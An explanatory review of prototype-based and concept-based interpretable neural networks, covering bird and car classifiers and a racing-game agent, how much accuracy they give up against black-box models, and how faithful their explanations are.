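# Interpretable-by-design agents and classifiers: what they cost in capability and whether their explanations are faithful

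## What makes a model interpretable by design, and what would the tax be?

A neural network is interpretable by design when the explanation of its output is a step in producing that output. An ordinary network turns an input such as a photograph into an answer through millions of small calculations that have no everyday meaning, so anyone who wants a reason for the answer has to reconstruct one afterwards. Over the past decade, researchers have built networks that route every decision through a layer people can read. The layer holds either similarities to stored examples (prototypes) or scores for properties with ordinary names, such as "black wings" (concepts). The value of these networks depends on how much capability they lose and whether the reasons they show are the ones that produced the decision.

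*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that identifies bird species. It finds patches of a new photograph that resemble patches of its training photographs, then adds up the resemblances for each species. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows an example with a clay-colored sparrow. Beside the test picture are four patches from other photographs, which seem to show a head, a throat, some feathers, and an abdomen with a leg. Heat maps mark where the network found each match.

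Another drives a car in a racing game. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, Kenny, Tucker and Shah took a program that had already learned to drive and made it base its decisions on prototypes. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, a copy of their code's documentation, the designers chose four driving concepts in advance: left turn, right turn, accelerate and brake. The car brakes when the scene in front of it resembles a stored braking scene.

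### Encoder, readable layer, output layer

Both networks have the same three parts, which Baniecki and Biecek (2025) write in a single notation in *Birds look like cars*. An encoder f, or backbone, turns the input x into a list of numbers, z = f(x). The list may have a hundred entries or many more, and no single entry need mean anything. The readable layer g turns z into another list, p = g(z), in which each entry is meant to measure how close the picture is to a certain prototype or how strongly a certain concept is present. The output layer h then turns p into the answer, usually by a weighted sum. Suppose a racing scene scores 0.2 for likeness to the left-turn example, 0.1 for right turn, 0.3 for accelerate and 4.0 for brake, and each score feeds only its own control. The car brakes, and a person could redo the output layer's arithmetic on paper.

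Nobody can work through the encoder f by hand, because it is normally the same kind of opaque network used in a black-box model, which has no readable layer.

A classifier such as ProtoPNet answers once per input and is usually scored on accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly. An agent acts repeatedly. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent as receiving an observation, choosing an action, and then receiving a new observation and commonly a reward, a number that measures immediate success. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Reward is therefore roughly the agent's equivalent of accuracy. But an agent's action changes what it observes next, so a readable layer that spoils one decision in fifty may spoil a whole run.

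*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) writes the ordinary racing policy as π(s) = W f(s) + b, where f encodes the game state s, W contains the weights, and b contains the added constants. The prototype version keeps f but computes the action from similarity scores instead of directly from the entries of f(s).

### Explaining afterwards

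The usual alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain a black box's answer without changing the black box. For images this is often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. Rudin objects that these maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially alike.

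Another post-hoc method trains a simple model to copy the black box's answers, then uses the simple model to explain them. If the copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misdescribes the original the other 10%. Even close agreement would not show that the two models reach their answers in the same way. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a copy that uses race could match the predictions fairly well. Someone reading the copy would then conclude that a defendant's race contributed to the prediction, although the original never used race.

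The line between interpretable-by-design and post-hoc methods is not always clear. Kenny and colleagues describe their racing agent as interpretable by design, while Vamshi and Yang say the same agent has "post-hoc interpretability", presumably because the prototypes are added after the agent has learned to drive. Faithfulness depends on how the agent produces its actions, and this agent computes them from the prototype scores, so it counts as interpretable by design. *This State Looks Like That* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by training an agent from the start to act through its own prototypes.

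### Must a readable model be worse?

The older view is that interpretable models usually have to give up some accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave decision trees, which sort cases by a branching series of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. As evidence, he compared their test errors on ten datasets. A single tree misclassified 12.4% of letter images and a forest 3.4%; for handwritten digits the figures were 17.1% and 6.2%. He concluded that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and advised seeking accuracy first and understanding afterwards. The same idea shaped a large US defence research programme on explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes an "inherent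 tension" between performance and explainability and illustrates it with a notional graph. Rudin scorned an earlier version of the graph for having no data behind it and no units on its axes.

Rudin (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019) calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should use models people can read. The claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a sensible meaning. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial risk score in the US justice system that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three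 prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

COMPAS is an odd stand-in for a neural network, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin remarks that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The case shows that using a secret and much longer formula did not improve accuracy. Her work on New York City's electrical grid is more direct evidence about complexity. There, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset, and being able to read the models let the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

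The general argument behind the examples relies on the Rashomon effect, Breiman's term for the existence of many different models with about the same error. If a dataset admits a large set of nearly-best models, Rudin reasons, that set probably includes a simple one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains where the large set comes from. Noise in the outcomes makes complex models generalise poorly, so analysts move to simpler families of models, in which a larger fraction perform about equally well. She also objects that Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows a tree by rules of thumb and can miss a better tree of the same size. The trees in his table may therefore perform somewhat worse than the best readable model available.

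The 2025 paper is just as useful for what it gives up. Rudin separates noisy problems, such as predicting re-arrest, where identical-looking cases turn out differently, from problems where the input settles the answer. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. In computer vision and language, she writes, enormously complex networks dominate, and the Rashomon effect may not exist there to the same extent. Breiman's table fits this reading in part: on the diabetes data, where even the forest erred 24.2% of the time, the single tree was barely worse at 25.3%. (The glass data fit less well, with 22.0% against 30.4%.)

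The argument does not cover bird photographs, and it probably does not cover driving from pixels either. No theorem guarantees that an accurate readable version of these networks exists, so the evidence has to come from measurement. For example, Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is "comparable" with that of its non-interpretable counterpart.

### The capability tax

The capability tax is the disadvantage of a readable layer relative to a black box with the same encoder, data and training. It can be measured as the points of accuracy or reward lost at equal effort, or as the extra compute a readable model needs to match the black box's performance. The first figure does not determine the second. More training may recover two missing points, but if a model's concepts leave out information the task requires, no amount of compute will recover them, and the tax in compute has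 no finite value.

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort news items, each a text with a photograph, into categories using concept scores. It classified 98.1% correctly, compared with 98.5% for the same kind of encoder fine-tuned without the concept layer. The tax of 0.4 points is small, but because both models were nearly perfect, it amounts to about a quarter more errors, from 1.5 to 1.9 per hundred items.

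In the racing game, the tax was extra training time, with no loss of reward. Vamshi and Yang report a mean reward of 219.56 for the black box and 220.91 for a prototype version on the same encoder. Their method for choosing prototypes adds a training stage of about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours when run in parallel. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can require more computation and expertise, but she thinks high-stakes decisions justify both.

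Much of the published evidence on the trade-off does not match its models this carefully, which can understate or overstate the accuracy lost. For example, a black box might reach 80% accuracy on a set of birds with an old encoder and 86% with a newer one, while a readable layer on the newer encoder reaches 84%. Comparing the readable model with the old black box makes readability seem to add four points, when it loses two against the black box with the same encoder. Comparing an old readable method with a modern network creates the opposite error. Rudin asks whether anyone would consider it fair to judge interpretable models by comparing CART from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

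### Faithful and plausible explanations

A low tax matters little if the readable layer shows the wrong reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people easily confuse. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people.

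An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In a hypothetical example, a classifier is trained on photographs in which nearly every clay-colored sparrow is sitting on the same wooden feeder, and it learns to recognise the feeder. When shown a new sparrow on that feeder, it gives the right species. Any birdwatcher would accept an explanation that cites the pale stripe on the crown and the buff breast, but that explanation is false because the network used neither feature. A faithful explanation would cite a patch of wood grain in the lower left corner. It would look absurd, but a user could learn from it that the classifier will fail in a forest.

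Faithfulness concerns the model's computation, so asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out users' success at a task as evidence. An explanation that merely looked neater whenever the model was correct would help users decide when to trust the model, but would tell them nothing true about how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, and ask for measurements of degree. Good measurements are still hard to find. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and treats validation as an open problem.

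Interpretability by design seems to avoid this difficulty, because an explanation that is part of the computation can hardly misrepresent it. Rudin says that such models supply explanations "faithful to what the model actually computes". This is almost trivially true of the three arrest rules, since a condition such as "more than three priors" can be checked directly against the defendant's record. Jacovi and Goldberg nevertheless advise treating every claim of inherent interpretability as unproven until someone tests it. They had in mind attention weights, the numbers a language network uses to weight parts of its input, which were taken for built-in explanations until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them.

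Their caution applies fully when an encoder comes first. The output layer h certainly computed the answer from the numbers in p, but a person reads each number as "this breast looks like that breast", and whether that is true depends on how f and g produced the number. In the feeder example, a prototype patch might show a sparrow's breast with a strip of wood beneath it, and the similarity score might respond only to the wood. The arithmetic from score to species would be exactly as displayed, but the reason given would be wrong. Even Rudin hedges in the caption to the sparrow picture, writing that one prototype "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". Baniecki and Biecek give an extreme example, a bird classifier that keeps 85% accuracy while its prototypes are pictures of cars.

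A correctly labeled score can still carry information about something else. A score for "striped crown" could track striped crowns well but also run a few hundredths higher whenever the feeder is in view, and an output layer can learn to use that difference. Researchers call this leakage. Moreau and colleagues therefore require a concept model to detect each concept correctly and to encode nothing beyond that concept in its score. The same applies to prototypes. A readable layer guarantees a faithful explanation only if its parts mean what a reader takes them to mean and no other information reaches the output through them.

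## How does a prototype classifier decide, and what accuracy does it give up?

After the encoder processes a photograph, ProtoPNet needs only subtraction, a logarithm and a weighted sum to identify the bird's species. Chen and colleagues developed it on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Later designers tested their models on the same dataset, but the published results are harder to compare than this suggests.

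### From photograph to species

ProtoPNet's encoder is a convolutional network, which preserves the rough layout of an image. It reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a patch vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes the corresponding part of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

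The network compares every prototype with all 49 patch vectors. It subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives a squared distance, d². It keeps only the closest patch, so a wing prototype can find its match wherever the wing happens to be. A formula then turns that smallest distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

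The logarithm is natural, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21 and a very distant one scores close to 0. The score is most sensitive near the prototype. Increasing d² from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the score by 2.2 points, while increasing it from 1 to 2 lowers the score by only 0.3.

The output layer computes a total for each species, called its logit, by adding up weighted similarities. Each prototype initially has a weight of 1 for its own species and -0.5 for every other. Suppose a photograph is compared with two prototypes of the clay-colored sparrow, at d² = 0.1 and 0.5, and one of the Brewer's sparrow, at d² = 1. The similarities are about 2.40, 1.10 and 0.69. The clay-colored sparrow's logit is 2.40 + 1.10 - 0.5 × 0.69, or about 3.15. The Brewer's sparrow's is 0.69 - 0.5 × (2.40 + 1.10), or about -1.06.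 A standard conversion of logits to probabilities then gives the clay-colored sparrow 98.5%.

Chen and colleagues train the model in stages. In the first, they hold the output weights fixed and adjust the encoder and the prototypes together. This training penalises wrong answers, pulls some patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. In the last stage they retrain only the output weights and push the negative ones towards zero, because they want few explanations of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one". If the negative weights in the example were zero, the logits would become 3.50 and 0.69 and the probability would drop to about 94%, but the answer would be the same and the reader would have fewer terms to check.

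### Why the prototypes must be real patches

Projection happens between those two stages, and the model's claim to be readable depends on it. After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers learned in training. It doesn't correspond to any photograph, so the model has nothing to show a reader. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species. The prototype is then the encoder's description of one part of a real photograph, and the explanation can display that part.

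Projection makes each prototype exactly equal to the encoder's description of a training patch, so the displayed patch shows what the network compares against. Without this step, a designer could still display the training patch nearest to each learned prototype, but that patch might be far from the prototype and illustrate something the network does not use. Projection does not establish that the encoder's description depends only on the pixels inside the displayed box. The next section covers faithfulness tests for this.

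Projection moves 2,000 prototypes, which could make the classifier less accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection can lower the correct species' logit, or raise a wrong one, by at most m × log((1 + δ)(2 - δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. If the leading species' logit is ahead by more than twice this amount, the prediction cannot change. This guarantee is weak because the product inside the logarithm is never below 2, so with ten prototypes per species the required lead is at least 13.9. Some confident predictions may have that lead, but for the others the only way to check is to measure accuracy before and after projection.

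### What later designs changed

To check a ProtoPNet decision in full, a reader must go through 2,000 similarity scores. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, shortened the task by arranging the prototypes as a decision tree. Each branching point of their ProtoTree holds one prototype, and the image goes right if it contains a good match and left otherwise. In one of their examples, the tree classifies a bird as a scarlet tanager after finding a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye.

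During training, every image goes both left and right at each branch. The share going right is exp(-d), where d is the distance from the branch's prototype to the closest patch in the image. The share reaching an endpoint, or leaf, is the product of the shares along its path. For example, if the shares along three successive branches are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the image reaches that leaf with weight 0.65. At test time the model can follow just the heaviest path, which gives the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test images. The tree needs about 202 prototypes for the 200 species and roughly eight decisions per image. Projection hardly affects accuracy, which was 82.19% before and 82.20% after. The displayed tree also revealed that one branch wrongly relied on the background. It separated gray catbirds from black terns by a green leaf in the background, because the terns in the training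 photographs usually had sky or water behind them.

PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different weakness in ProtoPNet, whose training rewards patches of the same species for being close to the same prototype, even if they look nothing alike. The paper gives the example of cartoons of children who are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog. A model could learn a single prototype that responds to both, and no person would guess what the two have in common. PIP-Net therefore first learns prototypes without class labels. It receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for instance with different colours, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype.

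PIP-Net's architecture is also simpler, because each prototype is one of the encoder's own output channels and there is no separate list of numbers to learn or project. At each position in the image, the channels have shares that add up to 1, and the model records each channel's highest share anywhere in the image as its presence score. For each class, the output layer multiplies these scores by non-negative weights and adds up the results. With presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and weights of 5 and 3, a class would get 6.9 points. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version for chest X-rays with 768 prototypes.

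Since evidence can only add to a class's score, an unfamiliar picture can score near zero for every class, and the model can then decline to classify it. PIP-Net, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the cat and dog photographs it was built for, also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. The drawback of dropping projection is that no single training patch defines a prototype. A reader has to work out what the patches that activate it most have in common, and *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes whose meaning is unclear.

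Vision transformers, a newer type of encoder, posed another problem because they let every patch exchange information with every other, so a patch vector may describe much more than its own part of the image. Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoPFormer*, found that putting ProtoPNet directly on such an encoder reduced accuracy and left many prototypes responding to the background. ProtoPFormer filters out background patches and adds "global" prototypes that describe the whole image, but it does not project its prototypes onto training patches, because projection hurt its accuracy. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, object that unprojected prototypes are arbitrary lists of numbers with no clear interpretation.

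Their own model, ProtoViT, restores projection. Each prototype consists of up to four small pieces, which the model matches one by one to neighbouring patches of the new image. The pieces can shift relative to each other, so a prototype of a bent wing can match a straighter one. Training also discards pieces that do not resemble the rest, so that a prototype does not mix, say, a wing with a belly. The rules that keep the pieces adjacent and alike lowered accuracy on birds only slightly, from 85.54% to 85.37%.

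### Accuracy against the same encoder

The original ProtoPNet paper still has some of the best-matched accuracy comparisons. Chen and colleagues trained six encoders with and without the prototype layer on the same cropped and augmented bird photographs. The table gives the percentage of test images each model classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Encoder | Black box | ProtoPNet | Difference |
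|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | -0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | -2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | -3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | -3.5 |

The average loss is only 0.8 points, but this understates the loss in practice because the prototype layer improved accuracy for the two weakest encoders and reduced it for the four stronger ones, which people would choose. The best black box is 2.1 points more accurate than the best ProtoPNet. With ResNet-34, errors rise by about a sixth, from 17.7 to 20.8 per hundred photographs. On a set of 196 car models, Chen and colleagues report differences of at most 3 points.

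Adding together the logits of three ProtoPNets with different encoders raises accuracy on birds to 84.8%, level with some of the best single networks of the time. This is weak evidence about how much accuracy a prototype classifier gives up, because three black-box networks would probably also do better together than one, and the combined model has 6,000 prototypes.

Different encoders may explain some of ProtoTree's lead on birds, where it scored 82.2% against 79.2% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34. ProtoTree used the larger ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, whereas ProtoPNet's encoder was pretrained on general images. On cars, where ProtoTree's encoder was also pretrained on general images, it led by half a point. However, ProtoTree was at a disadvantage on birds because its test images were uncropped. The ProtoTree paper compares the tree with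 published black-box models that scored 85.8% to 87.5%, but not with a plain classifier using the same encoder, so the accuracy lost by using the tree remains unknown.

PIP-Net's results show how much the encoder matters. Changing it from ResNet-50 to the more modern ConvNeXt-Tiny raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.3% on birds, from 86.5% to 88.2% on cars and from 88.5% to 92.0% on pets. These gains are as large as most of the differences between prototype designs. Nauta and colleagues compared PIP-Net directly with a black box on PartImageNet, which has 158 more varied classes. PIP-Net scored 85% and an ordinary ConvNeXt 91%, so PIP-Net made two-thirds more errors. They had not tuned PIP-Net much for this dataset, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Still, this is the largest loss among these comparisons, and it comes from the test least like sorting birds or cars.

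*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs with a plain ResNet-50. On birds, PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 82.0%. The paper lists the plain ResNet-50 at 81.2% in one table and 83.2% in another, so PIP-Net either gains 0.8 points or loses 1.2. On cars, PIP-Net scored 86.5% and the plain ResNet-50 84.1%. The paper's own model, PCMNet, reached 84.7% on birds, but it also passes features from outside its prototypes straight to the output layer, so some of its accuracy may come through a path that the prototypes do not explain.

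The transformer results are the most favourable to prototypes. Ma and colleagues give these accuracies on birds, having taken the first two columns from Xue and colleagues:

| Encoder | Black box | ProtoPFormer | ProtoViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 80.57 | 82.26 | 82.92 |
| DeiT-Small | 84.28 | 84.85 | 85.37 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 83.95 | 84.79 | 85.82 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ProtoViT outperforms the black-box versions of its encoders. However, they trained and tested ProtoViT on cropped photographs of birds, while the black-box results come from Xue and colleagues, who used whole photographs. Cropping removes distracting background and makes the bird larger. In the original ProtoPNet experiments, the three encoders tested both ways were 4.4 to 5.8 points more accurate on cropped birds. Transformers may benefit less, but even half that effect would erase ProtoViT's lead of 1.1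 to 2.4 points. ProtoViT also leads by 1.8 to 2.8 points on cars, but those black boxes were also trained using Xue and colleagues' procedure.

The comparison between ProtoPFormer and the black boxes is fairer, because Xue and colleagues ran both themselves and tuned the settings of each. ProtoPFormer is 0.6 to 1.7 points more accurate. But it doesn't use projection, so its prototypes don't correspond to actual patches. That makes it the less readable of the two transformers, and the more readable one has no comparison this well matched. Part of ProtoPFormer's gain may also come from filtering out the background, which could be done for a black box too. All three encoders are small, with roughly 5 to 22 million parameters, so adding a prototype layer to a large modern encoder might affect accuracy differently.

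Good evidence shows that prototype classifiers lose up to about three and a half points of accuracy when telling similar birds or cars apart, and with some encoders they can lose none. There is little evidence on other tasks. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on these models, 42 of them about images, and finds the approach underexplored outside fine-grained recognition. It still lists better predictive performance among the field's main research needs.

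### Explanation length, labels and training time

The designs differ more in the length of their explanations than in their accuracy. On birds, ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes, PIP-Net with ConvNeXt about 495 and ProtoTree about 202. For a single image, PIP-Net uses about ten prototypes across all classes, four of which support the predicted class, and ProtoTree uses about eight. The figure usually given for ProtoPNet is 2,000 per image. A reader needs all of them for a full check, but fewer to see why one species scored well, because after the final tuning a species' total comes mostly from its own ten prototypes. ProtoViT also has ten prototypes per species, each with up to four pieces, so its explanations are longer than those of PIP-Net and ProtoTree.

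Zhu, Fan and colleagues write in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that these prototypes usually focus on "repetitive and redundant concepts". A fixed number of prototypes per species encourages this, since a species with three distinctive features still gets ten prototypes. Sharing prototypes between species or removing duplicates helps, but Elhadri and colleagues note that nobody knows how to find the best number. A smaller set is easier to read, but each prototype may then have to represent more than one thing.

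Prototype models need a species label for each bird but no labels for parts such as its beak or wings, whereas the concept models discussed later usually need a label for every named property. The cropped-bird results also required someone to draw a box around each bird. Without the boxes, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%.

The added layers are small. In a ProtoTree of height eight, the prototypes and leaves account for about 116,000 of 24 million adjustable numbers. Training is more complicated than for an ordinary classifier, with several stages and extra settings to choose. PIP-Net needs ten passes through the data to form its prototypes, then 60 more for the full model. ProtoViT took roughly 16 hours to train on the birds with DeiT-Small. Ma and colleagues describe this as similar to other prototype models, but that comparison doesn't show how much longer it is than training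 the encoder alone. Running the finished model can also take more computation. PIP-Net uses a finer grid than ProtoPNet, 28 by 28 cells with ResNet-50, and Alehdaghi and colleagues measured 27.6 billion arithmetic operations per image for PIP-Net, compared with 18.4 billion for ProtoPNet.

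## Do prototype explanations match what the network computed?

A "this looks like that" explanation is true only if three conditions hold. The highlighted patch must be the part of the photograph that produced the similarity score. The stored prototype must represent what its picture shows, such as a striped crown. And the score must measure a likeness that a person would recognise.

### Where the evidence comes from

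ProtoPNet marks each match with a box on the photograph. To draw the box, it computes the prototype's similarity to every cell of the encoder's 7 by 7 grid, stretches this map smoothly to the size of the photograph, and encloses the highest 5% of the values. The procedure assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes only the top left of the photograph.

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, showed that this assumption is usually wrong. The receptive field of a patch vector is the set of pixels that can affect it. Each layer of a convolutional network computes its values from small windows of the layer before, often 3 by 3. With windows of that size, a value in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels and one in the second on 5 by 5, and the field grows faster once the layers start to shrink the grid. By the end of a deep encoder,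 it normally covers the whole photograph. Most encoders in the earlier prototype papers have a mean receptive field of 100% of the photograph, and the smallest, VGG-19's, is about 70%, whereas the display marks about 5%.

The box can also be in the wrong place. ProtoPNet uses the score of a prototype's best match and ignores where in the grid that match occurred. If the encoder swapped the grid's rows and columns, the model would therefore name the same species but draw its boxes in different places. To test how well the heat maps rank pixels, Carmichael and colleagues started from random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in the map's order, highest first, until the original similarity score returned. With one version of VGG-19, they had to restore 99.9% of the pixels using the usual map, but only 21.4% using a map drawn from the receptive fields.

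A receptive field only shows which pixels could affect a score, so the pixels inside the box might still determine nearly all of it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this by changing the rest of the photograph. For each test image, they found the prototype with the strongest match and drew a box around the top 10% of its map. A search procedure then made 40 rounds of small changes to the pixels outside the box, each chosen to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes could not lower it.

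They ran the test on ProtoPNet and three of its variants, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool, all with the same type of encoder. They also retrained each model to rely less on the surroundings. The table gives the average fall in the similarity score and each model's accuracy on unmodified bird photographs, both in per cent.

| Model | Fall in score | Fall after retraining | Accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
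|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 1.7 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 8.4 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 1.7 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 0.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 |

The changes also lowered accuracy, from 76.4% to 68.2% for ProtoPNet and from 82.5% to 70.4% for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's accuracy fell further even though its scores moved less, perhaps because one wrong branch in a tree can lead to the wrong species. These results show that the box leaves out pixels that can change the decision. They don't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from outside the box, because they come from a deliberate search for damaging changes.

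One retraining method covered random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise. The other passed each photograph through the network twice, blanking out everything outside the highlighted region the second time, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. The second pass adds about 40% to the training time. Accuracy did not fall in the best version of any of the four models, which suggests that ProtoPNet, for example, had been using the surroundings even though it could be as accurate without them.

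Carmichael and colleagues used a stricter remedy in their model, PixPNet. It takes patch vectors from an earlier layer of the encoder, where receptive fields are smaller, and displays the full receptive field of each match, so no pixel outside the displayed region can affect the score. With VGG-16, accuracy on uncropped birds was 79.8% when a patch vector could depend on 52.5% of the photograph, and 76.4% when it could depend on 15.7%. A similar reduction lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with VGG-13 and 3.0 points with VGG-19. Some of that loss may occur because using an earlier layer also makes the encoder shallower. The more accurate versions are hard to call part-based, because a region that covers half the photograph will often contain the whole bird.

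While building PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's published code used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training. None of the successors whose code they examined used separate photographs for this, so the published accuracies of these models may be somewhat too high.

### What a prototype stands for

If a prototype represents a sparrow's breast, its best match should be on the breast across different photos. Researchers can check this because the bird dataset includes hand-marked body parts. In one common test, a prototype is consistent if its matched region contains the same body part in at least 80% of the photos of its species where that part is visible. In the figures that Carmichael and colleagues collected, 24.9% of ProtoPNet's prototypes pass, compared with 21.5% of ProtoTree's, 63.1% of TesNet's and 69.5% of PixPNet's with VGG-16. The encoders differ,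 so the ranking is rough, but most of ProtoPNet's prototypes clearly do not consistently track one body part.

An inconsistent prototype could still have a meaning, such as orange plumage wherever it occurs. A consistent one can also mislead, because a prototype that always lands on the breast may respond to the breast's colour, streaks or outline, and the picture doesn't show which.

The network measures likeness by comparing lists of numbers from its encoder. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that things with similar numbers need not look alike to a person. In two experiments, they made ProtoPNet's explanations misleading by using crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts. People hardly notice compression at ordinary settings, so a match that depends on it is not the resemblance that the display suggests.

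Baniecki and Biecek went further and replaced every prototype in ProtoViT models trained on birds with patches from photographs of cars. For each prototype, they chose the patches that the encoder rated most similar. They then fine-tuned the models to the new prototypes. With the CaiT-XXS-24 encoder, accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. It fell by 2.5 points with DeiT-Small and by 6.7 points with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest encoder.

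The resulting explanations have the usual form but are absurd. One model's explanation for identifying a least auklet, a small seabird, is mainly that the bird's eye resembles a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. The model also matches blue birds with blue bodywork and black wings with black car doors. Baniecki and Biecek warn that someone who sees only small patches might not notice the substitution, since people readily find resemblances when they expect them.

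The prototypes may work like landmarks. The distances from a house to enough landmarks fix its position, whether the landmarks are churches or petrol stations. Similarly, 2,000 similarity scores may capture the encoder's description of a bird well enough for the output layer to recover the species, whatever the prototypes depict. Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they replaced the prototypes with patches from 13 bird species that are not in the dataset, CaiT-XXS-24 reached 85.6%, almost exactly its score with cars, so it made little difference for that encoder whether the prototypes were pictures of birds. DeiT-Tiny fits the reading less well, since it did better with the unfamiliar birds (79.7%) than with the cars (77.8%).

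The experiment shows that high accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful. It doesn't prove that ordinary prototypes are meaningless, because the attack requires full access to the model and an ordinary ProtoViT does store patches of the right species. PIP-Net is immune to this substitution because it stores no patches to replace. But Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone who controls a prototype model's training can make it give wrong answers on chosen inputs while the displayed explanation hides the cause.

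### Encoding each part alone

Vision transformers make the location problem worse because their patches exchange information through self-attention in every layer, or block. After a few blocks, a wing patch's token (the list of numbers that represents it) may also contain information about the head, the tail and the branch. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much prototype classifiers rely on this mixing.

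Their isolation audit encodes each region used in a model's explanation separately. They remove the tokens of all other patches before the first block, so nothing from the rest of the photograph can affect the encoding. The model then classifies the bird from these encodings by its usual rule. They first run the audit on the unchanged trained model to measure how much its accuracy depended on information from other patches. They then retrain its last four blocks and output layer on isolated regions and repeat the audit to measure how much of the lost accuracy the design can recover without that information.

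Two other measures use altered photographs. Both start from a model's reported evidence for each part, which is how much that part is supposed to have contributed.

- *Cross-part conflation* is the change in a part's evidence when all the other parts are removed from the photograph, added up over the parts and divided by the total original evidence.
- *Retained evidence* is the evidence still reported for a part after its own pixels are removed, added up and divided in the same way.

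Suppose a model assigns 4, 3 and 3 units of evidence to a bird's head, breast and wing. When each part is scored with the other parts removed, the figures become 3, 2 and 4. The changes add up to 3 of the original 10 units, so conflation is 30%. If each part is instead blanked out in turn and the model still assigns 3.5, 2.5 and 2 units to the missing parts, 8 of the 10 units remain, so retained evidence is 80%. If a model took its evidence for each part only from that part, conflation would be zero and any retained evidence would come from the replacement pixels.

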